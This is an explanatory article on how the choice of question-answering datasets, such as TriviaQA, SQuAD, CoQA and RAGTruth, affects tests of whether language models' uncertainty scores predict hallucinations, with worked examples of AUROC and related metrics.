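# Choosing Datasets to Test Whether Language Models' Uncertainty Predicts Their Errors

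## How an uncertainty score is tested on questions with known answers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write false statements as fluently as true ones. Researchers call many of these false statements hallucinations. Some methods for catching them use the model's uncertainty. A model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token. A model that spreads its probability over many different answers to a question is presumably more likely to give a wrong one. An uncertainty estimator gives an answer, or the question itself, a score that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. A system with a good estimator could decline to answer doubtful questions or look the matter up first.

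Researchers test uncertainty estimators on datasets of questions with known answers, and the choice of dataset has a large effect on the outcome. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 estimators on four datasets with three small models from 2023. When the model stayed the same and the dataset changed, average agreement between the rankings of the estimators was only 0.09 to 0.13, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When the dataset stayed the same and the model changed, agreement ranged from 0.30 to 0.71. These models are old and the exact figures may not hold for newer ones, but the pattern is reason enough to look closely at how a dataset affects the result.

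### One test from start to finish

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked LLaMA 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, questions such as "Of which European country is 'fado' the national music?" The model answered "Portugal", which matches the reference answer, the one the dataset records as correct. The researchers then asked the same question several more times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and the model kept naming Portugal. An estimator that looks for disagreement among repeated answers therefore gives this question a low uncertainty score.

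A correctness function then marks the answer right or wrong. It can be a rule that compares strings, a program, or an LLM judge, which is a second language model prompted to grade the first one's answer. It usually compares the answer with the reference answer, and in this case the two agree. The question now has one score and one mark. Because the estimator didn't use the reference answer and the correctness function didn't use the score, any relation between scores and marks is an empirical result. Farquhar and colleagues repeated this for 400 test questions from each of their datasets.

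The usual summary of such a test is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. For a small test, you can calculate it by counting, as with the six invented answers and scores below.

| Question | Model's answer | Reference answer | Score | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
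| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | George Eliot | George Eliot | 0.05 | right |
| Which metal has the symbol Fe? | Iron | Iron | 0.10 | right |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney | Canberra | 0.20 | wrong |
| In what year did the Suez Canal open? | 1869 | 1869 | 0.45 | right |
| Which river flows through Florence? | Tiber | Arno | 0.70 | wrong |
| Which element has atomic number 73? | Tungsten | Tantalum | 0.90 | wrong |

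Pairing each of the three wrong answers with each of the three right ones gives nine pairs. Tungsten, at 0.90, and the Tiber, at 0.70, both score above all three right answers, so six pairs are in the right order. Sydney, at 0.20, scores above George Eliot and iron but below 1869, which adds two more. The AUROC is the share of pairs in the right order, with a tie counting as half a pair, so here it is 8/9, or 0.89. Random scores would give an AUROC near 0.5, and a perfect estimator would reach 1.

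The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten, or taking logarithms, leaves it unchanged, so it can be used to compare estimators whose scores are on quite different scales. However, a high AUROC doesn't show whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of error. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) accept this limitation in *Semantic Uncertainty* because checking the probabilities themselves would require adding up the model's probability for every possible wording of the correct answer, and nobody can list all the wordings for free text.

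### The estimators

Four estimators are common in this literature. The simplest is sequence probability, the probability the model assigns to its whole answer. It is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token, given the question and the tokens before it. A low product means high uncertainty. (Software often reports the negative logarithm instead, which doesn't change the AUROC.) Longer answers get lower products even when their token probabilities are just as high. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a four-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.66 and a forty-token answer has one of 0.015.

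Perplexity removes the effect of answer length by averaging. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and it is 1.11 for both of those answers. But averaging can hide one doubtful token among easy ones. Suppose the model gives a year, written as a single token, a probability of 0.1. The perplexity is 10 if the year is the whole answer, but about 1.13 if the year ends a sentence whose nineteen other tokens each have a probability of 0.99.

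P(True) prompts the model to grade its own answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). After the model has answered, a second prompt repeats the question, lists several other answers sampled from the same model, and asks whether one proposed answer is "True" or "False". The probability of "True" is the model's confidence, so a low value means high uncertainty. In the example prompt that Kuhn and colleagues reprint, the question is who the third president of the United States was, the list has Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each, and the proposed answer is James Monroe. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reports that without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) is close to 50% for typical answers and is a poor guide to the real chance of being right. Kuhn and colleagues therefore put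 ten solved examples in the prompt, and Farquhar and colleagues up to twenty. The prompt that Agnimo and colleagues print has none, so two studies that both report a result for "P(True)" may have tested rather different things.

Semantic entropy, from Kuhn and colleagues, accounts for the different ways a model can word the same answer. Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out probabilities are. It is the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed. It is zero when a single answer has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these three strings is 0.94, which overstates the model's doubt because the first two mean the same thing. Merging them gives Paris 0.9 and London 0.1, and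 the entropy drops to 0.33. Kuhn and colleagues compare this with a case where the same three probabilities go to Paris, Rome and London. Those answers all differ in meaning, so the entropy stays at 0.94.

In practice the method has three steps:

1. Sample a number of answers to the question, typically ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other in the context of the question, and a language model makes that decision.
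3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

When the probabilities are unavailable, as they were for GPT-4 at the time of Farquhar and colleagues' study, the share of sampled answers in each group can be used instead. Errors tend to occur in the second step, grouping the answers. On a question in that study about the launch of BSkyB's digital television service, the grouping separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", so the entropy was high even though the answer was correct.

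Sequence probability and perplexity score one particular answer, while semantic entropy is calculated for the question from several sampled answers. The answer that is marked need not be one of those samples. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, marked a separate answer, which they generated with almost no randomness to represent the model's best attempt.

Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of model and task, against 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. Semantic entropy, the best method they tried, did well above chance but still put roughly one pair in five in the wrong order.

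### Declining to answer

AUROC measures how well the uncertainty score ranks wrong answers above right ones. Someone building a question-answering system may care more about how much accuracy rises if the system declines the questions with the highest scores. Farquhar and colleagues measure this with rejection accuracy, the share of right answers among the X% of questions on which the model seems most confident.

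This example uses the same six invented answers. With all six kept, accuracy is 0.50, so the error rate, the share of answers that are wrong, is 50%. Declining the question about element 73 raises accuracy to 3/5, or 0.60, and declining the one about Florence as well raises it to 0.75. Declining the Suez Canal question next lowers accuracy to 0.67, because that answer was right. Once the Sydney question is also declined, only right answers remain, so accuracy is 1.00 with two questions left and with one. The area under the rejection-accuracy curve, or AURAC, summarizes these accuracies in one number. Averaging the six values gives a rough estimate of 0.753.

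The AURAC depends heavily on the model's underlying accuracy. A useless estimator that declines questions at random leaves accuracy unchanged on average, so for a model that is right 90% of the time it has an AURAC of about 0.90, well above that of the fairly good estimator in the example. This matters when comparing AURACs across datasets, because error rates vary by dataset.

The prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR, corrects for it by measuring the gain over random declining as a fraction of the largest gain possible. In the form that Agnimo and colleagues give:

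PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random)

Each A is the area under a curve of average answer quality against the share of answers kept. A_score comes from declining answers in the order given by the estimator, A_random from declining them at random, and A_oracle from declining the worst answers first. A PRR of 1 means the estimator did as well as the oracle, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative value means it did worse than chance. In the example, an oracle would decline the three wrong answers first and average 0.808, while random declining averages 0.500. The PRR is therefore (0.753 − 0.500) / (0.808 − 0.500), or about 0.82. Unlike AUROC, PRR works as well with marks on a sliding scale as with right-or-wrong marks, which is useful for long answers that are partly true.

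### Hallucination and factual error

So far, "wrong" has meant "different from the reference answer". Studies in this field often make the stronger claim that a score detects hallucinations, which requires a definition of hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) classifies hallucinations by the source the output should agree with. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the text in the prompt or is unsupported by it. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the model's training data, and the prompt neither supports nor refutes it. A factual error is content that is false, regardless of what the prompt or the training data contained.

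False answers and hallucinations overlap, but neither category contains the other. Bang and colleagues imagine a model whose training data end in September 2023. Asked late in 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it describes the Tokyo Games of 2021. The answer is false, since Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but it is consistent with the model's training data, so they do not count it as a hallucination. In another of their examples, the prompt contains a document stating that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they were held. A model that replies "Paris" gives the true location but commits an intrinsic hallucination. In their example of an extrinsic hallucination, the model is asked about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, and describes its stock.

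Older papers may use "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" differently. Bang and colleagues took the two words from a 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues, which used "extrinsic" for anything that could not be verified from the source text. A claim that simply has no basis in the supplied document is extrinsic by the survey's definition but intrinsic by Bang and colleagues' definition.

The definition of extrinsic hallucination is also hard to apply strictly, because hardly anyone can search a model's entire training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a substitute, assuming that most advanced models trained on it. Agnimo and colleagues point out that well-known sets of trivia and search questions lack even that assurance. A model that misses one of those questions has made a factual error, but whether it has also hallucinated depends on whether the answer was in its training data, which usually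 nobody has checked.

### Correctness as a stand-in for uncertainty

A dataset is valid to the degree that its results measure what the study claims to measure. Some toolkits now run dozens of estimators under identical conditions. Agnimo and colleagues, who use one, observe that such toolkits make results comparable but do not make them valid, because the results still depend on what counts as a correct answer.

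No dataset records how uncertain a model truly was. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, call the lack of such labels a fundamental challenge for the field. The labels would be difficult to produce because researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of uncertainty in generated text. Agnimo and colleagues treat it as some property of the model's probability distribution over answers, but they acknowledge that their experiments never estimate that property independently. Like other researchers, they compare each uncertainty score with the quality of the answer.

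The table of six answers shows where this substitution can mislead. If the model answers "Sydney" nearly every time, a low uncertainty score describes the model accurately, but the test still counts it against the estimator. Farquhar and colleagues built semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change when the model is sampled again. Their tests also count repeated errors, so they regard their figures as a lower bound on how well it detects them. The Suez Canal answer may be the opposite case, a lucky guess for which the score of 0.45 was fair but made the estimator lose a pair. Marking errors can also distort the result. If the correctness function had wrongly rejected "1869" because the model buried it in a long sentence, the AUROC would have risen from 0.89 to a perfect 1. Santilli and colleagues prove that marking errors unrelated to the scores only pull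 the AUROC towards 0.5, whereas errors that rise or fall with the scores favour some estimators over others.

How much of this happens depends on the kind of dataset. With short factual questions such as the one about fado, the model answers closed-book, from what it learned in training, and is marked on whether its answer agrees with one short reference answer. The test treats a wrong answer as a sign that the model was unsure of the fact. Agnimo and colleagues' example of this kind is PreciseWikiQA, a set of questions generated from Wikipedia pages. They use an LLM judge to mark the answers and leave out the cases in which the model declined to answer.

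Open-book questions come with a source text, and answers are judged against it. In the Mars example, the right answer is "Mars", and "Paris" is marked wrong. Errors on these questions therefore stand in for uncertainty about what the text supports rather than uncertainty about the world. In RAGTruth, a collection of summaries and other responses based on supplied documents, human annotators highlighted every passage that the document didn't support. Agnimo and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains at least one such passage. The responses average 194 tokens, so a single score for a whole response may be tested on whether it detects one unsupported phrase.

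An open-ended prompt such as "Write a paragraph on the life of the mathematician Emmy Noether" has no single reference answer. A model could correctly write that she was born in Erlangen and taught at Göttingen, then add a Nobel Prize she never won, so somebody has to decide how to mark a partly correct response. Farquhar and colleagues marked claims instead of whole answers, splitting biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims and labelling each one true or false by hand. In LongWiki, the long-answer task of *HalluLens*, a program also splits the response into claims and checks them against Wikipedia, but the response gets a single mark. This mark combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, measured against a quota of 32. When Agnimo and colleagues calculate AUROC, they treat any response with a mark under 0.5 as an error. A response of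 ten claims, all supported, gets 0.48, so a high uncertainty score for it counts in the estimator's favour even though the response is only too short and contains nothing false.

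## The case for short factual questions answered from memory

A factoid question is one whose complete answer is a name, date, number or short phrase. For example, "Barack Obama" fully answers "Which politician won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2009?", so graders don't have to decide how long a good response should be or how to score a half-true one.

Short factual answers are easier to mark in large numbers. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) used question-answering datasets because completely open-ended tasks would have needed expensive human evaluation. Each model gave 20 sampled answers to each of 9,960 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and an OpenAI language model marked the answers, almost 200,000 per model. Farquhar and colleagues labelled the claims in their biographies by hand and had 150 claims.

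Errors on these questions also have a fairly plain cause. When a model gets a question and no text, it has to answer from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) called this "closed-book question answering" and used it to measure how much knowledge a model had stored. Later experiments support that use. For *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models on anonymized text so that they would learn language but few facts. On closed-book questions from SQuAD, a dataset about Wikipedia articles, an ordinary model with three billion parameters was right 39.7% of the time, and a counterpart trained on anonymized text was right 1.9% of the time. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that small models of every size it covers were more accurate on questions whose answers appeared in their training data. A wrong closed-book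 answer is therefore often a sign that the model never learned the fact, or learned it badly, and a good estimator should give high uncertainty scores in such cases.

Short factual questions are also a simple test, and an uncertainty estimator that does poorly on them is unlikely to do better on a page of mixed claims. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, concentrate on factoid questions because leading models without a search tool still hallucinate even on these. Clear right and wrong answers also let them calculate how many right answers must be withheld to reduce errors at a given AUROC. In their simulation, a model errs on 25% of questions and its confidence scores have an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the errors to 5% means withholding 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published results,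 it still means withholding about 28%.

### Where the questions came from

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains 95,956 question-answer pairs that enthusiasts wrote for 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. The average question is 14 words long. A typical one describes the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War and asks which 1961 commando film it inspired (*The Guns of Navarone*). In a sample of 200, about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. The researchers also attached documents to each question and checked them by having a human annotator answer from the documents alone. The annotator reached the recorded answer for 79.6% of questions with Wikipedia pages and 75.3% of those with other web pages. In some of the failures, the documents lacked the necessary facts.

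NQ-Open contains questions that people typed into Google Search, whereas people who write quizzes already know the answers. It dates back to *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, in which Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) made "open" versions of five datasets that require a system to find the evidence itself. In their tests, ordinary keyword search was good enough when the questioner already knew the answer, but a search method trained on examples beat it by up to 19 percentage points when the questioner was looking for one. The usual closed-book test sets, as listed in *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge* (2022), have 3,610 of these Google questions and 11,313 from TriviaQA.

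BioASQ's name and questions come from an annual life sciences challenge. One of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, apparently from this dataset, is "What is the function of the stard10 protein?" The reference answer describes it as a lipid transfer protein. LLaMA 2 Chat answered that it regulates a signalling pathway called mTOR. When sampled again, the model said the protein had a role in cell migration, and then that it had a role in cell division through a different enzyme. This is barely a factoid question, since its answer is a description, but semantic entropy should detect errors of this kind.

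Yona and colleagues classify TriviaQA and the Google questions as "head knowledge", meaning facts about well-known things. For the "long tail" of rare facts, they point to PopQA, SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified. Their example of a long-tail question is which American television station first showed *To Serve and Protect*, a Canadian reality series. PopQA's questions come from Wikipedia. SimpleQA, from 2024, includes questions chosen to be hard for advanced models, and about 80% of it comes from Wikipedia, according to Bang and colleagues. Its graders sort responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. SimpleQA Verified is a 2025 revision by Haas and colleagues.

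A language model writes the questions for PreciseWikiQA. Bang and colleagues start with 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages and rank them by harmonic centrality, which is higher for pages that other pages can reach through few links. They use this as a rough guide to how often a page's content appears in training data. They divide the pages into ten bins, from the rarest to the best known, and pick 500 pages at random from each. For each page, the model reads one section and writes a question about it, and a separate prompt produces the answer from the same section. If the section doesn't contain the answer, the model tries another question. The researchers discard questions with answers longer than ten words. When they checked a subset by hand, 97.2% of the reference answers were correct.

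### Reading tests without the text

TriviaQA and SQuAD both began as reading comprehension tests, in which a system has to find the answer in a document it is given. Researchers turned them into closed-book tests by leaving the document out of the prompt. Removing the document affects the two sets of questions quite differently because the original teams worked in different orders.

Joshi and colleagues started with questions from quiz writers and collected documents afterward. They ran each question through Bing, looked up the Wikipedia pages of the people and things it mentioned, and kept the documents that contained the answer. The quiz writers never saw those documents, so their questions make sense without them.

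Crowdworkers wrote the questions in *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) while looking at paragraphs from 536 articles, which were sampled from the 10,000 most prominently linked pages of English Wikipedia. Each worker had about four minutes to write up to five questions on a paragraph and highlight the answers in it. This produced 107,785 questions, including "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?" The source sentence lists the current faculty of a university, including "Shakespeare scholar David Bevington". Without the paragraph, a reader can't tell which university the question is about or what date "currently" refers to. Any Shakespeare scholar with a university post would be a sensible answer, but only Bevington counts as right.

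This can make an uncertainty estimator look better than it is. A model that names a different scholar each time gets a high uncertainty score and a wrong mark, which counts as a success for the estimator even though the question is at fault. "Which governing bodies have veto power?", from a passage on the European Union, has the same defect. Other questions, such as "What causes precipitation to fall?" (gravity), can be answered without the passage. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) reports that BART, an early text-generating model, had difficulty with closed-book SQuAD, and attributes this both to poor retention of details and to trouble using what the model did retain. Questions like the one about the faculty may also have contributed. Anyone who uses SQuAD closed-book should first screen out questions that depend on their passage.

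### The 2024 evaluation on five datasets

Farquhar and colleagues ran their main evaluation on TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ, NQ-Open and SVAMP, a set of elementary-school arithmetic word problems. They withheld the source passages throughout, because models given the passages were right too often for a meaningful study of confabulation. They tested six models: three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct. The averages cover all 30 combinations of dataset and model.

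The model was prompted to answer "in a single brief but complete sentence". Answers averaged 96 characters (standard deviation 70), even though a name or a number would have answered most of the questions. GPT-4 marked the answers because counting shared words fails when a sentence is compared with a two-word reference answer.

Semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for naive entropy, which ignores meaning. The prompt probably accounts for part of this gap, because full sentences can be reworded in far more ways than one-word answers. However, the advantage was steady across models, with semantic entropy averaging between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size.

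Having several datasets in the same format also let the researchers test a classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal state. It averaged 0.687 and did worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets. Semantic entropy avoids that problem because it needs no training examples.

These figures show what worked on models from 2023. They also mix different kinds of error, since a model that fails an SVAMP problem has usually made a mistake in arithmetic or reasoning rather than lacked a fact. They cannot be compared with the results in Kuhn and colleagues' paper from the year before. Farquhar and colleagues explain in a blog post that bugs had made those earlier results much worse than they should have been. They had also changed the entropy formula and marked answers with a language model instead of substring matching. Two AUROCs for "semantic entropy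 on TriviaQA" may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

### Facts that strong models rarely miss

A test of error detection needs errors, and each new generation of models makes fewer of them on the older datasets. The error rates below are calculated from the accuracies that Lin and colleagues report, averaged over all the sampled answers.

| Model | Error rate on TriviaQA | Error rate on Natural Questions (closed-book) |
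|---|---|---|
| OPT (2022) | 74% | 91% |
| LLaMA (2023) | 39% | 76% |
| LLaMA 2 (2023) | 24% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023 version) | 13% | 37% |

Models have improved much since then, so a leading model of 2026 presumably misses far fewer than 13% of TriviaQA questions. If it missed 1% of a sample of 400, there would be four wrong answers, and each would be in a quarter of the pairs that the AUROC counts. Moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.25.

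A low error rate compresses other measures too. With GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the area under the rejection-accuracy curve could range from 87%, if questions were declined at random, to 99%, if an oracle chose which to decline. On Natural Questions the range was 63% to 91%. Lin and colleagues compared a count of the different meanings among the sampled answers with a graded version of that count, which scored 2 points higher on TriviaQA and 6 points higher on Natural Questions. Dividing these gains by the available range, as the PRR does, gives 0.17 and 0.22. Most of the difference between the datasets was therefore due to scale, though rescaling can't make up for a shortage of wrong answers.

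A larger test set would yield more errors from an accurate model, but faulty reference answers may account for many of those errors. At an error rate of 2%, the full TriviaQA test set would yield about 226 wrong answers. In PreciseWikiQA, 2.8% of the checked references were faulty. At that rate, 5,000 questions would include about 140 bad items. That many could ruin the test for a model that gets a hundred questions wrong, though they would hardly matter for one that gets thousands wrong.

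The better reply is to ask about rarer facts. Bang and colleagues found that models released in 2024 made many errors on PreciseWikiQA. The last column of the table below shows their percentages applied to 5,000 questions.

| Model | Declined to answer | Wrong when it did answer | Wrong answers, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 2,160 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 27% | 580 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 48% | 410 |
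| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14% | 85% | 3,670 |

Results are harder to interpret when models decline questions. Llama 3.1 8B attempted only about 850 of the 5,000, and the Llama and Claude models declined most often on the rarest material. If a study drops the declined questions, as Agnimo and colleagues did, it probably loses many of the cases in which the model was most unsure. The estimator then has to find errors among only the questions the model attempted, which is harder than ranking all 5,000. A dataset can also be too difficult for a small model. Qwen 2.5 7B answered only 13% of the questions correctly, and AUROC depends on right answers as much as wrong ones.

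More recent evidence favours SimpleQA Verified. Yona and colleagues plot results from 2025 in which most leading models answered nearly every question and made many errors. The models that made fewer errors did so by declining to answer much more often, and none came close to combining high accuracy with a high answer rate. Newer models may have narrowed that gap, and a search tool would probably narrow it further, since most SimpleQA facts are on Wikipedia. The error rate to plan with is the chosen model's own rate in a trial run with its tools switched off.

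Few people ask a chatbot about rare facts, such as where a Canadian reality series had its American debut. An estimator that does well on such questions may do better or worse on the everyday ones in NQ-Open, so researchers studying a general question-answering system have reason to include both kinds of question.

### Leaked questions, outdated answers and missing names

Much of the text models train on comes from the public web, and so do many test questions. Bang and colleagues say this overlap has already made TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, too easy for models to be useful as a test. TriviaQA's questions are especially likely to be in training data because they were on quiz websites before the dataset existed. Joshi and colleagues removed those sites from their search results when they gathered documents, but a company collecting training text may well leave them in.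 A model that has seen a question with its answer may repeat the answer confidently and still fail when the question is reworded.

Leakage does limited damage to a comparison of estimators on a single model, because a memorized answer is still correct and should get a low uncertainty score. However, leakage leaves fewer errors to detect and makes the result a weaker guide to how the estimators would do on new questions. It does more damage to comparisons between models, because outsiders rarely know which model has seen which questions.

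PreciseWikiQA gets around the problem by generating 5,000 new questions for each evaluation. A model may know the Wikipedia page, which is what a closed-book test is meant to measure, but it is unlikely to have seen the question. Over three runs with different questions, Bang and colleagues found that the rates at which models erred or declined had an average standard deviation of less than 1.01%, and the ranking of models stayed the same. Testing whether the ranking of uncertainty estimators is equally stable requires separate repeated runs.

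Answers also go out of date. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl. In 2023 the answer could be 2017 or 2018, because the February 2018 game belonged to the 2017 season. The Eagles won again in February 2025, so both answers are now wrong. A model that confidently gives the new date would be marked wrong under an old answer key, and a good uncertainty estimator would lose points for giving that answer a low uncertainty score.

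The remedy is to remove questions that contain words such as "latest" or "currently" and keep those tied to a fixed date. TriviaQA has many questions tied to a date. In Joshi and colleagues' sample, 34% of the questions specified a time frame, as in "What was photographed for the first time in October 1959". Generating new questions helps only if the source text is also recent. PreciseWikiQA uses a collection of Wikipedia pages from September 2023, so a question written from it today can still have an outdated answer.

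Finally, a right answer can have several names. TriviaQA includes the question "What fragrant essential oil is obtained from Damask Rose?" A model could reply "attar of roses", "rose otto" or "rose oil", and a rule that accepts only one would reject the other two. Dataset builders can list alternatives in advance, which is easier when the answer is a Wikipedia title, because Wikipedia records other names that lead to the same article. For SQuAD's development and test questions, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two more answers from other workers. When a dataset has several reference answers, Farquhar and colleagues show them all to the LLM judge and ask whether the response matches any of them. Some marking errors remain, but a name has only a handful of variants to list, far fewer than the possible wordings of a correct paragraph.

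## The case for questions that come with a source text

People often ask a chatbot about a document they provide, such as a contract, a news story or a car manual. Many commercial systems provide source text automatically through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. An uncertainty estimator that works only when a model answers from memory would be of little use in these systems.

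A source text also makes marking easier, because a grader only has to compare the answer with the text, as with the document that put the 2024 Olympics on Mars. The grader doesn't have to settle what is true in the world, which is often the hardest part of marking a closed-book answer. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), annotators mark a statement as supported if the article supports it, even when the statement is plainly false.

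### Reading tests with the text left in

*CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018) contains 127,000 questions from about 8,000 conversations, each about a passage from a source such as a children's story, novel, school exam or news article. In each conversation, one crowdworker asked the questions and another answered them. The answerer first highlighted the words in the passage that supported the answer, then edited them into a natural reply.

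In one story, Jessica is turning 80 and expects a visit from her granddaughter, her daughter and her daughter's husband. The questioner asks whether she planned to have any visitors and then, "How many?" The reference answer is "three". The highlighted sentences name all three people, so a reader can check the answer in seconds even though the word "three" isn't in the passage. Jessica exists only in the story, so no outside fact can conflict with the answer.

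The researchers collected three more answers to every development and test question. They asked each new worker to guess the original answer and then showed it to them, which kept the conversation coherent and raised agreement by 5.4% in a pilot. Human answers had an F1, a measure of word overlap between two answers, of 88.8%. Readers answering independently would probably have agreed somewhat less.

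Two features of CoQA affect uncertainty tests. In a sample of 150 questions, about 70% depended on earlier turns, as "How many?" does, so the prompt has to include the conversation as well as the passage. About a fifth of all answers are "yes" or "no". Semantic entropy gives little information on these questions, since the sampled answers can usually fall into only two groups, and a model that guesses will be right about half the time.

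SQuAD is a much fairer test when the model can see the paragraph. The question about the Shakespeare scholar "currently on the faculty" then has one clear answer, which a grader can check in the paragraph. But the model often has to do little more than find the right phrase in about 120 words.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) made the task harder by adding questions that the paragraph cannot answer. According to *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021), crowdworkers wrote 53,775 of these questions while looking at articles from SQuAD. The crowdworkers tried to make them resemble the answerable questions so that a system couldn't spot them by their wording. A strong system of the time scored an F1 of 86% on the original SQuAD but 66% on the new version, SQuAD 2.0. The unanswerable questions are also easy to grade because any specific answer is wrong,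 so the grader only has to check whether the model declined.

### Marking support instead of truth

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to longer responses. Six models from 2023 each completed the same 2,965 tasks, producing 17,790 responses. In 989 of the tasks, the model answered an everyday question using three web passages. In the others, it summarized a news article or described a business from its Yelp record.

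Two annotators independently highlighted the unsupported parts of each response, and a third review followed if they differed considerably. They agreed 91.8% of the time at the level of whole responses and 78.8% at the level of highlighted spans. They also sorted the spans into four types:

| Type | In the source | In the response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of the 500 injured people travelled to Kathmandu by road | A team airlifted them |
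| Subtle conflict | A law denies protection to "disparaging" trademarks | The law covers "disqualified" trademarks |
| Evident baseless information | A divorced woman met her ex-husband's former bandmates at a 2006 premiere | The couple reconciled |
| Subtle baseless information | A customer praises a restaurant's happy hour | The happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm |

Under such a scheme, a true statement can count as a hallucination. Chen and colleagues give their annotators an example about the film *Toy Story 5*. The source article reports that Pete Docter defended the decision to make the film, and the model's answer calls him the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar. That was his job, but the article doesn't mention it, so the correct label is "Not Mentioned" and the answer counts as unfaithful to the source.

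Niu and colleagues follow the same rule but add an extra label to unsupported spans that may be true. They applied this label to 1,928 of the 14,289 highlighted spans (13%), and to 29% of the highlighted spans in question-answering responses. They use the rule because a model's stored knowledge may be out of date, so RAG systems usually instruct the model not to add facts of its own. RAGTruth's question-answering prompt included that instruction, so an added fact was a mistake even if it was true. The prompt for news summaries did not, which makes the rule harder to defend there.

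These spans can make a good uncertainty estimator look bad. A model may assign a high probability to Docter's title. The estimator then gives the title a low uncertainty score, which is reasonable for a true and familiar fact, but the test counts it as a missed hallucination. The extra label lets researchers run the analysis with and without such spans, and a study that uses RAGTruth should report both results.

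RAGTruth is still in use, for example in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). However, its annotations apply to particular responses from 2023 models. Testing a newer model's uncertainty requires that model's own responses, and somebody has to annotate them. *LUMINA* (2025), for instance, uses an extended test set with annotated responses from Llama 3 8B.

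Measuring one model's internal state while it processes another model's response is a poor substitute for using the model's own responses. Chen and colleagues tried both with ReDeEP, a detector that uses internal signals from Llama 2. With the 13-billion-parameter version, the AUROC fell from 0.798 on that model's own RAGTruth responses to 0.727 on the responses of all six models. With the 7-billion-parameter version, it fell only from 0.747 to 0.737.

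### Why CoQA and TriviaQA became a pair

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on about 8,000 CoQA questions with their passages and 8,000 TriviaQA questions without any. The largest model they tested, OPT with 30 billion parameters, answered 82.3% of the CoQA questions and 50.6% of the TriviaQA questions correctly. They counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures how many words it shares with the reference answer in the same order, was above 0.3. By this measure, the model got roughly 1,400 CoQA questions and 3,950 TriviaQA questions wrong. The passages explain only part of the gap, since the questions also differ in subject and style.

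The model's wrong answers also varied less on CoQA than on TriviaQA. When it got a question wrong, its ten samples had an average of 3.89 different meanings on TriviaQA but only 1.77 on CoQA. When it got a question right, the averages were 1.89 and 1.27. Disagreement between samples was therefore a weaker sign of error when the model had a passage to read. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, although bugs that Farquhar and colleagues later reported make these exact values unreliable.

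Using both CoQA and TriviaQA was most informative about the effect of answer length. Kuhn and colleagues compared ordinary entropy with a version that averages the log-probability over the tokens, as perplexity does. Averaging made a large difference on CoQA and none on TriviaQA. They attribute this to the reference answers, which are nearly all a word or a short phrase in TriviaQA but vary more in CoQA. If they had tested only on TriviaQA, they would have concluded that adjusting for length doesn't matter.

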